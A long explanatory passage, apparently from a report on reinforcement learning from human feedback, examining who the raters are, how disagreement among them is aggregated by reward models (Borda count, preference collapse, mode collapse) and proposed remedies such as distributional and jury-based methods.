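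Google replied that raters give useful feedback on style and format as well as content. It said that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help it measure how well its systems work. The reply is reasonable as far as it goes, since someone who knows no medicine can still see that an answer about drug doses is badly organised. The danger lies in how Google combines the ratings. If a confident, tidy answer with the wrong dose receives high marks from people who judged only its layout, a single average score will hide the error unless Google uses the raters' notes to separate the two kinds of judgement. (A later section takes up whether experts judge such answers better.)

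### What developers keep to themselves

OpenAI published how it screened InstructGPT's raters and how often they agreed. For current models, the leading laboratories generally do not publish how many raters they use, the raters' countries and qualifications, what share of the work the busiest raters do, or how often raters agree. Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's current raters comes from leaked documents and from contractors who, as Cox notes, were not permitted to speak to the press.

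Even the leaks leave much unknown. According to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, a Russian-language summary of the Project Lily investigation, the material does not identify which model the raters are helping to train. International Business Times Australia notes that OpenAI gave no detailed public reply in the report on raters' use of AI. Mercor told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI, but its statement does not specify whether it also withdraws that person's earlier ratings.

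## Would different raters produce a different model?

Different raters would probably give a language model a different tone and different ways of handling contested questions. They would make much less difference to whether it follows instructions or avoids open abuse. The direct test is to train copies of one model on different groups' ratings. Many studies instead ask new people to judge finished models, which is easier and shows which people a model suits, but not how training on their ratings would have changed it.

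### Forty raters as a sample

Suppose the public is evenly divided over whether a chatbot should joke back when a user makes a crude request, and each person has a firm view. A developer hires 40 people at random. Chance will push the share who favour joking away from 50%, with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) ≈ 0.08

or 8 percentage points. About a quarter of such pools would miss by more than that.

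Unequal workloads make the error larger. Suppose five of the 40 supply 60% of the comparisons, or 12% each, and the other 35 share the rest equally at about 1.14% each. The effective number of raters is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

1 / (5 × 0.12² + 35 × 0.0114²) ≈ 13

This pool is no more reliable than 13 people who work equally, and its standard error is about 14 points.

Training can magnify a small sampling error. If the public is evenly divided between joking and refusing, a random pool of raters could still favour joking by 58% to 42%. With the drift penalty used in earlier examples (β = 0.1), full training on that pool's preferences multiplies the model's odds of joking by about 25. Another random pool could favour refusal by the same margin, which would multiply the odds of refusal by the same factor.

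The choice of raters matters far less when most people agree. If 95% of the public prefer one answer, the standard error for 40 raters who label equal amounts is 3.4 points, and a random pool will practically never have a majority for the other answer.

Hiring more raters reduces sampling error but not the bias that comes from how a developer finds them. Suppose 60% of people who take up rating work favour joking, while the public is evenly divided. The share of raters who favour joking will average 60% whether the developer hires 40 of these people or 10,000. The larger pool reduces the standard error from 8 points to half a point, but its average is still 10 points above the public's.

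Ouyang and colleagues explain that OpenAI kept InstructGPT's pool of raters small to make close communication easier with people doing the work full time. They acknowledge that the group did not represent everyone the models would affect.

### InstructGPT's held-out raters

OpenAI had the unscreened raters described earlier, who had supplied no training data, compare answers from different models. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the raters who had trained it. For the largest models, the reported preference for InstructGPT was 85% ± 3%. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the models were not simply overfitting to the training raters' preferences.

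That conclusion is reasonable, but the test was easy to pass. On tasks where an answer should use only information from the prompt, GPT-3 made things up 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. People with very different tastes would notice such failures. The held-out raters may also have had much in common with the first group, since OpenAI hired both through the same vendors.

An overall preference rate, like the overall agreement rate, can hide a conflict over the small share of sensitive prompts. If 7% of prompts were again sensitive, and the training raters preferred InstructGPT's answers on 70% of those but the held-out raters on only 30%, that conflict would change the overall rate by 2.8 percentage points, less than the published margin of error.

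Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and say that researchers still need to study broader groups of users and prompts on which people disagree about the right behaviour. The held-out raters preferred the model to GPT-3, but it had been trained on other people's comparisons. Training on their own comparisons might have produced a model they liked better still.

### Choosing a model with PRISM

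For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited a much broader group of 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through the research platform Prolific. The group included samples matched to census data in the United Kingdom and the United States. Everyone spoke English, and the group as a whole still leaned towards White, Western and educated people.

Participants completed a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a language model. The researchers then asked them to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two on something that reflected their values and two on something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes a good answer, so participants had to apply their own standards. The researchers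 also told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, partly to stop length from influencing the scores.

The ranking of the 21 models depended on who was rating them. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. The ranking also depended on the subject of conversation. A model called Zephyr did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

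Some of these changes may be due to chance. They are among the largest from many combinations of models and groups, and small groups give unstable rankings. When Kirk and colleagues drew 100 participants at random, sampling noise spread collective preference fairly evenly across the top ten models. A regional group of that size could therefore rank the models differently even if its members had no distinctive taste.

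The researchers also applied their ranking method to votes from Arena's public website. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Arena's data, and open models such as Zephyr did better. Different raters could explain this, but the prompts also differed, since Arena's users asked more often about coding and other practical tasks. Comparing people who asked nearly the same thing gives stronger evidence. One cluster of prompts, about whether God exists, came from seven religious and seven non-religious participants. Kirk and colleagues report that people's preferences still differed within clusters like this one.

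The researchers then simulated letting different groups choose a model. A random sample of people picked the model it rated highest on average, and the researchers measured how well that model suited everyone else. As the sample shrank from 100 people to ten, the risk of picking a poorly liked model rose. Samples of 100 American men made worse choices for the US population than representative samples of 100 did. Samples of 100 White Americans made better choices for the population as a whole than representative samples did, but worse ones for people who were not White, a loss that the population average would not show.

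In PRISM's US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice among the four on screen, compared with 25% if all the models had been equally popular. No single model would have given most people their first choice. But the participants were comparing finished models, so the results show how raters' verdicts differ and don't show how much a model would change if it were trained on them.

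### Training on one group's ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, trained models on different groups' ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. One prompt asked why Australian women are so aggressive and stupid. The answers came from a model without safety filtering, so many were offensive. Each participant rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness (how well the answer recognised and considered the user's emotions) and three other qualities.

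The groups rated the answers somewhat differently. The study reports that men rated them as 18% less toxic than women did, but the 18% is a difference in odds (an odds ratio of 0.82), so the gap is smaller than it sounds. If half of women judged an answer toxic, this ratio would imply that about 45% of men did.

The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to fine-tune seven models of one to 14 billion parameters. They trained separate versions on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the results. The table compares the differences between groups with the effects of other choices.

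| Comparison | Quality | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Five-point scale instead of a two-point scale | Toxicity | −0.044 |
| Training on everyone's toxicity ratings instead of no fine-tuning | Toxicity | −0.242 |
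| Training on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings instead of no fine-tuning | Emotional awareness | +0.083 |

For toxicity, the difference between women's and men's ratings was about a seventh of the effect of fine-tuning. Changing the rating scale made slightly more difference than changing the raters' gender, and changing the rule for combining conflicting ratings made more difference still. For emotional awareness, the gaps between groups of raters were more than half as large as the gain from fine-tuning.

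Ali and colleagues stress that the effects were consistent across all seven models, but all seven were trained on the same groups' ratings. The consistency therefore does not show that another sample of liberals and conservatives would produce the same gap. The groups also rated partly different answers. For example, the 138 Black participants could have supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, from a pool of 1,761 prompt–answer pairs. A White group with the same number of ratings would mostly have judged other pairs. Some of the difference between the trained models may therefore come from the answers each group rated rather than from the raters.

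The results for emotional awareness are harder to interpret because GPT-4o-mini was the judge. Conservative and Black participants rated the original answers higher for this quality than liberal and White participants did, yet GPT-4o-mini gave lower marks to models trained on their ratings. These participants may have had a different idea of emotional awareness from the standard GPT-4o-mini applied, and the models may have learned it. The researchers checked GPT-4o-mini against two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement, but two experts cannot represent every group's standard.

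Members of the same group did not agree closely either. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives.

### Comparing models with the public

An older approach is to check whose opinions a finished model's answers resemble. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) put opinion-survey questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and measured how closely their answers matched those of the US public. Four of the models were only pretrained, and the other five were also fine-tuned on human feedback.

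This design cannot isolate the influence of raters, because the models also differed in size, data and training method. According to the study, a model's answers can depend on how a prompt is formatted, so the effect of formatting could be mistaken for a difference in opinion. Survey questions also differ from what most users ask. A model that picks a moderate option from a list may still take a side when someone asks for advice about a family quarrel.

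*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Meta, avoided the last problem by testing models on everyday requests. YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 prompts and, for each one, chose among four answers in their own language. Most prompts had answers written to express different values. Some sets of answers contrasted secular and traditional outlooks, and others contrasted self-expression with an emphasis on economic and physical security. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely and used GPT-4o to judge which values the answers expressed.

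People in every country were spread widely around a balanced position. In English, almost all the models leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and their range covered only 41% of the participants. They leaned the same way, but less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and security-minded answers.

The spread among people is probably exaggerated. About 14 of the 20 prompts concerned these two dimensions, so if they were equally divided, a person's score on each rests on about seven choices at most. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score of someone who picked at random among the value-laden answers would have a standard deviation of about 0.15. Random choices alone would therefore scatter people in every direction from the middle, but they would not explain why the models leaned to one side, because they would cancel out in the average.

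It is harder to say whether raters caused the lean. Twenty-one models from different developers had much the same lean, perhaps because the developers hired similar people, gave them similar instructions or pretrained on similar text. Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning contributes. Chua and colleagues cite 2024 research in which multilingual models tended to give answers suited to English-speaking cultures even in other languages, and this tendency could increase after fine-tuning on human feedback.

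### When all the answers are alike

Raters can teach a model a preference only if the answers they compare differ in that respect. Zhang and colleagues at Meta give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model produces only secular answers, both groups have to choose among those, and their choices contain no information about this preference.

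The Meta researchers tested how much this matters by replacing human raters with GPT-4o. They took opening prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o always choose the answer closer to a particular value, such as tradition. Its choices matched hand labels on 86% of test comparisons between secular and traditional values, and on 78% of those between self-expression and security. They then trained two Llama models on these choices with several methods, including direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning.

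Fine-tuning on comparisons between PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models, barely moved the Llama models towards the chosen value. The fine-tuned models won about half of their head-to-head comparisons with the original Llama models. The researchers then asked a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". Models fine-tuned on comparisons between these more varied answers won about 70% to 90% of the time.

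GPT-4o acted as an extreme rater pool in which everyone pursued the same single value. If even that pool could not change the model when the answers were alike, swapping one ordinary group of people for another would probably have little effect in that situation. Human raters would likely produce figures lower than 70% to 90%, because they also care about accuracy, length and tone. GPT-4o also judged the finished models, so they were tested against the same standard used to train them.

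The team used the same technique to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The work was spread fairly evenly, with a mean of about 65 comparisons per rater and a median of 67. A random sample of 3,603 people would have a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points on a question that divides people evenly. But the raters came through a data-labelling platform, so the remaining error depends mostly on who signs up for such work. The researchers made subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, which covered 2,215 of the raters.

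Community Alignment is large enough to train separate models for some countries. *PLURAL* (2026), a later dataset on values in different countries, describes PRISM as too small for this and too skewed towards the West. Its experiments with Community Alignment used 53,988 rows of training data from raters in India and 32,648 from raters in Brazil.

### Which behaviours depend on the pool?

PRISM's opening survey suggests that changing the raters would most affect the importance given to a model's alignment with their values. Participants scored the importance of various qualities in a language model from 0 to 100. Alignment with their values averaged 54, and the scores were widely spread. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, and most people gave them high scores. A different pool of raters is unlikely to put alignment with their values above these three qualities.

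However, people want different things from a model when it comes to tone, emotional support, humour, religion and politics, so the choice of raters can determine which kind of answer wins. The emotional-awareness results fit this pattern, though they are too uncertain to show how large the effect would be in a commercial model. Groups differed sharply on some DICES conversations and hardly at all on others, which suggests that the effect would also vary from prompt to prompt.

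A developer's instructions can matter more than the choice of raters, even for style. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, listing several possible answers when one was clearly right. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because OpenAI had told raters to reward humility in the model's answers. A different group of raters following the same instruction would probably have produced the same hedging.

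## What does a model learn when its raters disagree?

Ordinary training on pooled comparisons favours the answers that win most often. The trained language model then tends to give those answers far more often than the raters' votes would justify. Both effects follow from the arithmetic of the training, and developers can change either.

### No names in the data

As an earlier example showed, an ordinary reward model cannot distinguish four raters who all find a choice close from four who are firmly split three to one. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) attribute this to hidden context, their term for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Hidden context includes momentary lapses, the criterion a rater had in mind, and the rater's identity, since developers usually pool the comparisons anonymously.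 The reward model gives each answer only one number, so that number has to combine the effects of all these factors.

Asking each rater to make the same comparison twice would distinguish the two cases. Raters who each pick A three times in four repeat their own choice 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), while raters with firm but opposing preferences repeat theirs every time. But the standard loss function does not use information about which comparisons came from the same rater.

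### The highest average win rate

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that an ordinary reward model ranks answers by Borda count, which here means the share of comparisons an answer wins, averaged over all the alternatives. The name comes from an election rule that gives a candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks lower. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give any answer any score, and the same number of comparisons for every pair of answers.

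Suppose a user wants help with a wedding speech, and raters compare a rude joke (A), a mild joke (B) and a toast with no joke (C). A majority of 55% ranks A first, then B, then C. The other 45% dislike rude jokes and rank B first, then C, then A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, rude joke | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 |
| B, mild joke | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 |
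| C, no joke | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 |

A beats each rival by a majority, so voting theorists would call it the Condorcet winner. But every rater prefers B to C, which gives B a higher average than A and therefore the highest reward. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these figures puts B about 0.53 points above A, which implies that 63% of raters prefer B to A, when only 45% do. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists failing to choose a Condorcet winner as a known failure of Borda's rule.

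B may still be the better answer. Nobody ranks it last, while 45% of raters rank A last. If each step in a ranking matters equally, B also satisfies the raters most on average.

The influence of C is harder to defend. If C makes up less than a tenth of the answers in the comparisons, and A and B share the rest equally, A gets the highest reward instead, although no rater has changed their mind. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that this sensitivity to the mix of answers remains even with unlimited data, and that it also affects direct preference optimisation. In one of its examples, raising a third answer's share from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. A developer can therefore affect which answer gets the highest reward by choosing which models write the candidate answers.

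Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda's rule also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose some of the people who like rude jokes falsely claim to prefer the plain toast to the mild joke. If they make up more than 35% of all raters, the mild joke's average falls below 0.55 and the rude joke wins. Few paid raters would know enough about the training method to try this, but an organised group of users might.

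### How strongly people feel

A comparison records which answer a rater prefers but not how much the choice matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose their satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, is as follows.

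| | Answer mentions the grant | Answer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| High-income students (80%) | 6 | 7 |
| Low-income students (20%) | 8 | 2 |
| Average | 6.4 | 6.0 |

Mentioning the grant gives higher average satisfaction. But if each student picks the answer that suits them, leaving the grant out wins 80% of the comparisons and gets the higher reward.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover how answers rank by average satisfaction from anonymous comparisons, so more data would not solve the problem. They also show that ordinary reward modelling does get the ranking right when disagreement affects every answer alike, as random errors of the same size would. The method is therefore better suited to careless raters than to a minority with a lot at stake. Giving less weight to strong feelings can also be an advantage, since they note that catering to the people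 with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Shirali and colleagues describe a related effect, which they call mediocrity promotion. In one example, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries both give higher average satisfaction than medium ones, but medium summaries get the highest reward. They win about 50.3% of comparisons against each of the other two lengths.

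The researchers found a real case in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider buying an electric vehicle. They estimated how strongly Republicans, Democrats and everyone else favoured each of the four replies. The winner under Borda's rule was only the second or third choice of every group, while "not at all likely" was favoured most strongly on average. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because the researchers selected the question and the respondents were reporting their own plans, not judging which reply was best.

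Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad the result can get. They put satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that a person picks A over B with probability

sigmoid(k × (satisfaction with A − satisfaction with B))

where a larger k means that choices follow satisfaction more reliably. A method's distortion is the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average the method achieves, for whichever population makes this ratio largest. If each person supplies one comparison, the distortion of any method is at least

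(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

At k = 5, a person picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 more than 99% of the time. The minimum distortion is still about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best average. For large k, the worst-case distortion of ordinary reward modelling is at least about twice the minimum, and it can grow exponentially with k when drift from the starting model is limited. These bounds apply to the least favourable populations and do not measure how often real raters resemble them.

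### From a majority to near-unanimity

Reinforcement learning can then make a model give one answer far more often than another whose reward is only slightly lower. How much more often depends on β, the strength of the drift penalty. If the starting model gives two answers equally often, the trained model's odds of giving the majority's answer are the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. If raters split 60/40, their odds are 1.5. The model's odds are also 1.5 when β = 1, but rise to 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, when β = 0.1. The table shows how often the fully trained model would give the majority's answer.

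| Raters' split | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 75/25 | 75% | 90% | over 99.9% |

With β = 0.1, B's lead of 0.53 points in the wedding example makes the mild joke about 200 times as common as the rude one, even though more raters prefer the rude one. The 80/20 majority for leaving out the Pell Grant makes omitting it about a million times as common as mentioning it.

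In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the near-disappearance of minority preferences "preference collapse". They point out that without a drift penalty, the model would always give the majority's answer, even if raters were split 51/49.

Their main concern is a starting model that already favours one answer. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A, but the starting model gives A only 1% of the time and B 99%. With β = 1, the trained model gives A about 1.5% of the time, and with β = 0.1, about 37%. A strong penalty (high β) preserves the starting model's preference, while a weak one (low β) can exaggerate the majority's. Matching the 60/40 split would take a β of about 0.08 here, but 1 if the starting model were neutral. Developers normally use the same β for every prompt.

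Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the starting model usually gave one answer a far higher probability than the other. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks with every token. This makes the finding less alarming, because a model could tell rude jokes 60% of the time even though the exact wording of any one joke is extremely rare.

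As a remedy, they replace the drift penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the best model gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r. Used alone, the term would also encourage gibberish, so they apply it only to answers that the starting model gives more than a minimum probability. This reduced the mismatch between the model's preferences and the reward model's by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. But in the Llama run, average answer length grew from 108 to 254 tokens, and fluency and variety both got worse by the researchers' own measures.

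*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the drift penalty only opposes. It proposes dividing each answer's reward by the probability that the model gives that answer, so that training makes probabilities proportional to rewards. Bradley–Terry scores would need converting first, because they have no fixed zero.

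### Narrower output

The same tendency could make a model's output less varied in general, which researchers call mode collapse. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Robert Kirk and colleagues, first released in 2023, as evidence that fine-tuning reduces variety in meaning and creativity. (He is not the Kirk of the PRISM dataset.) *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) also describes a loss of calibration. A pretrained model's probabilities often match how frequently its answers are right, but after fine-tuning on human feedback, they may lean too far towards the most likely answer.

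People who write with such models can produce more similar texts. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites one study in which AI help raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike, and another in which essays written with InstructGPT had less varied content.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute the narrowing to the ratings. Drawing on cognitive psychology, they argue that raters systematically favour familiar text. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, raters tend to prefer answers that are more probable under a pretrained model, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward model that predicted raters' preferences perfectly would therefore also learn this bias.

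A slight bias in raters' choices can have a large effect on the trained model. Suppose two jokes are equally funny, and the starting model tells the more familiar one 60% of the time. Raters choose the familiar joke in 55% of comparisons, only because it is familiar. The reward gap is ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20, which multiplies the odds of telling the familiar joke by about 7.4 when β = 0.1. The trained model then tells it about 92% of the time. This can happen without any disagreement between raters, since they could all have the same slight bias, and hiring more raters would not remove it.

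The proposed remedy, called verbalized sampling, requires no further training. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. If this recovers variety, fine-tuning has made the less familiar answers rare but has not erased them from the model.

Much of the technique's benefit may come from asking for many answers at once, rather than from the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested simple questions that have many answers, comparing the technique's original prompt with a plain request for all the answers. With up to 100 answers per question, the original prompt covered 78% of the possible answers with GPT-4o and 89% with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The plain request covered 93% and 92%.

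Other remedies change the training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* describes methods that keep rare but good answers when selecting training data, give more weight to unusual answers, or reward novelty directly.

Variety in a model's outputs also matters for later training. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on a sampling method and unrelated to the dataset of the same name, explains that when a model keeps repeating one solution, reinforcement learning gets no feedback on better ones. It also describes fine-tuned models as concentrating on a small set of familiar outputs.

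Fine-tuning does not always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models produce more varied output than the human texts they should match, and that fine-tuning on examples can correct either too much or too little variety. That result concerns training on demonstrations, and the paper accepts that training on preferences has reduced variety. Developers may want less variety when a question has one right answer.

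### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, a method that predicts a range of scores for each answer. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and another predicts a probability for each of several fixed scores. The developer can then judge an answer by the low end of its range, which penalises answers that some raters would strongly reject.

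The researchers tested this on Anthropic's 2022 dataset, in which raters judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They mixed the two kinds without labels, so the criterion became hidden context. They then checked how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a model into giving harmful answers.

| Reward model, trained on the mixed data | Scored the harmful answer higher | Matched raters on helpfulness |
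|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, judged by the low end | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from using the range cautiously, since both new models did worse than the ordinary one without that caution. The researchers tested only reward models here, so the effect on a finished chatbot could differ.

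Caution would also penalize harmless answers that divide people, such as the rude wedding joke. A wide range may come from a real conflict, an ambiguous prompt or poor ratings, so the researchers recommend that developers read the answers with unusually wide ranges.

### Looking for an unbeaten mix

Nash learning from human feedback searches for the mix of answers that no other mix beats in the pooled comparisons, rather than assigning each answer a single score. Gölz and colleagues show that, for large k, its distortion matches the lowest that any method can achieve, even with a limit on drift.

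However, this guarantee concerns average satisfaction in the worst case and does not specifically protect minorities. With no limit on drift, Nash learning would always choose the rude wedding joke, which 45% of raters rank last, and always leave out the Pell Grant.

### Protecting the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, models the preferences of different groups separately and trains the language model to raise the reward of the least satisfied group. In the college example, the lowest satisfaction is 6 if the answer mentions the grant and 2 if it doesn't, so a model trained this way would mention the grant.

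However, comparisons cannot show which group is worst off, because they reveal only differences between scores. Adding five points to both of the low-income students' scores would fit the same comparisons. Those students would then score 13 with the grant and 7 without it. The lowest score across both groups would be 6 with the grant and 7 without it, so the method would now leave the grant out, even though no student's choices had changed.

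For this reason, Shirali and colleagues argue for using the average reward across types of user. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards gives the same ranking for every set of scores consistent with the comparisons. In the example, mentioning the grant has the higher average reward both before and after the five-point change.

But averaging preferences requires a common unit, which the Bradley–Terry formula provides by treating more consistent choices as a sign of larger differences in reward. A rater who chooses consistently therefore counts for more than one who wavers, even if both care equally. As discussed earlier, some ratings may express no preference at all, and averaging cannot supply one.

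### Juries and personal rewards

Another approach is to model individual raters. In jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model predicts how each rater would judge an item. The developer decides what kinds of people should sit on a jury, and the jury's predicted verdict becomes the label. Sorensen and colleagues found that past ratings help predict a rater's later disagreements, which suggests that this can work if the developer has enough ratings from each person.

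A jury makes it explicit whose views count, but someone still has to choose the jurors. If eight of ten jurors represent high-income students, the verdict is to leave out the grant, but if only five do, the jury is tied. Predicted ratings can also misrepresent people, especially if they depend on demographic details, which are a poor guide to individual ratings.

A developer can avoid needing a common verdict by training personalised rewards for each person or type of user. These suit questions of taste, such as summary length. No single model would have been the first choice of most PRISM participants, so personalisation might please many more people. But the developer has to learn each user's preferences and, as Shirali and colleagues note, train and store separate reward models. They add that a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety may sometimes matter more than individual preferences.

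Training one shared model on data labelled by type of user is also difficult. Shirali and colleagues found a loss for direct training that gives the highest average reward if every type of user judges every comparison. But it uses only the comparisons on which all types agree, and the researchers prove that no loss of this kind can use the comparisons on which types disagree.

### Who decides whose view prevails?

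Social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences, offers no neutral way to resolve these disagreements. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can turn individual rankings into a collective ranking while meeting a few basic fairness conditions. One condition, which the wedding example violates, is that the group's choice between A and B should not depend on a third option, C.

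According to Lambert, a co-author, a 2024 position paper by Conitzer and colleagues argues that social choice theory should guide how developers combine conflicting feedback, including whose preferences count. The same year, Ge and colleagues applied the field's standards to reward learning and concluded that the Bradley–Terry approach fails some basic ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* argues that every method of training on preferences contains a rule for making collective decisions, whether or not the developer chose it deliberately.

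The comparison with elections has limits. Dai and Fleisig observe, in work the same paper cites, that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce a vast number of answers and changes as developers collect more data. Researchers can therefore use voting theory to work out what a training method would do in simple cases, but not to settle which method would work best in a real model.

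There are good practical reasons to pool everyone's comparisons. Pooling is inexpensive, requires no personal information about raters, and often produces a compromise that few people hate. When nearly everyone prefers the same answer, most reasonable rules for combining preferences will choose it. Much of the remaining disagreement concerns length and format, where a poor compromise does little harm. There is less evidence for the alternatives, and much of it comes from mathematical examples and small models.

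The case for pooling is weakest for prompts where a minority has much more at stake than the majority, because pooling hides that difference. Developers could keep pooling as the default and treat those prompts separately, but they would first have to find them. Recording an anonymous code for each rater would help and take very little effort. Shirali and colleagues show that pairing each comparison with another by the same person is enough for a partial correction towards the average reward, even if the developer knows nothing else about that person.

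## When raters agree, are they right?

Raters who agree can all be wrong. A judgement is repeatable if other raters, or the same rater on another day, would make it again. It is valid if it measures what the developer wants to measure, such as whether an answer is true. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare two ways to grade legal work. They warn that high agreement does not guarantee validity, because raters may all be responding to surface features only loosely related to quality.

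### When a majority helps

The case for pooling judgements rests on a calculation known as Condorcet's jury theorem, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose one of two answers is correct, and five raters each have a 70% chance of picking it, independently of one another. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

If 25 raters are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if they all make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, however many raters the developer hires.

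Most pools probably fall in between. Suppose each rater is right 90% of the time on three-quarters of the items, but only 10% of the time on the rest, which contain a trap such as a confident false claim. One rater's average accuracy is still 70%. A majority of five is almost always right on the ordinary items and almost always wrong on the traps, so it is right about 75% of the time, and adding raters would hardly change that.

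| | Independent mistakes | Traps on a quarter of items | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one rater | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Agreement rate | 58% | 82% | 100% |
| Accuracy of a majority of five | 84% | 75% | 70% |

In this example, the pool of raters who agree least has the most accurate majority vote. A developer who picked the pool with the highest agreement rate would therefore get less accurate majority votes.

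### Length

Raters tend to prefer longer answers. A longer answer may contain more of what the user needs, but raters make a mistake when they let length make up for errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that raters' scores rose with length until the answers became repetitive. They also cite a study of programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors.

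LMSYS (2024), the group behind Arena's public website, estimated how much length and formatting had affected visitors' votes and adjusted its ranking to correct for them. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* explains that the website later corrected for emojis and emotional tone as well.

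Raters still preferred longer answers in research from 2026, though often only modestly. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen answers were slightly longer on average than rejected ones, but that length alone did not distinguish them. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), people rated longer answers higher whether they read or heard them, and the effect was stronger for text.

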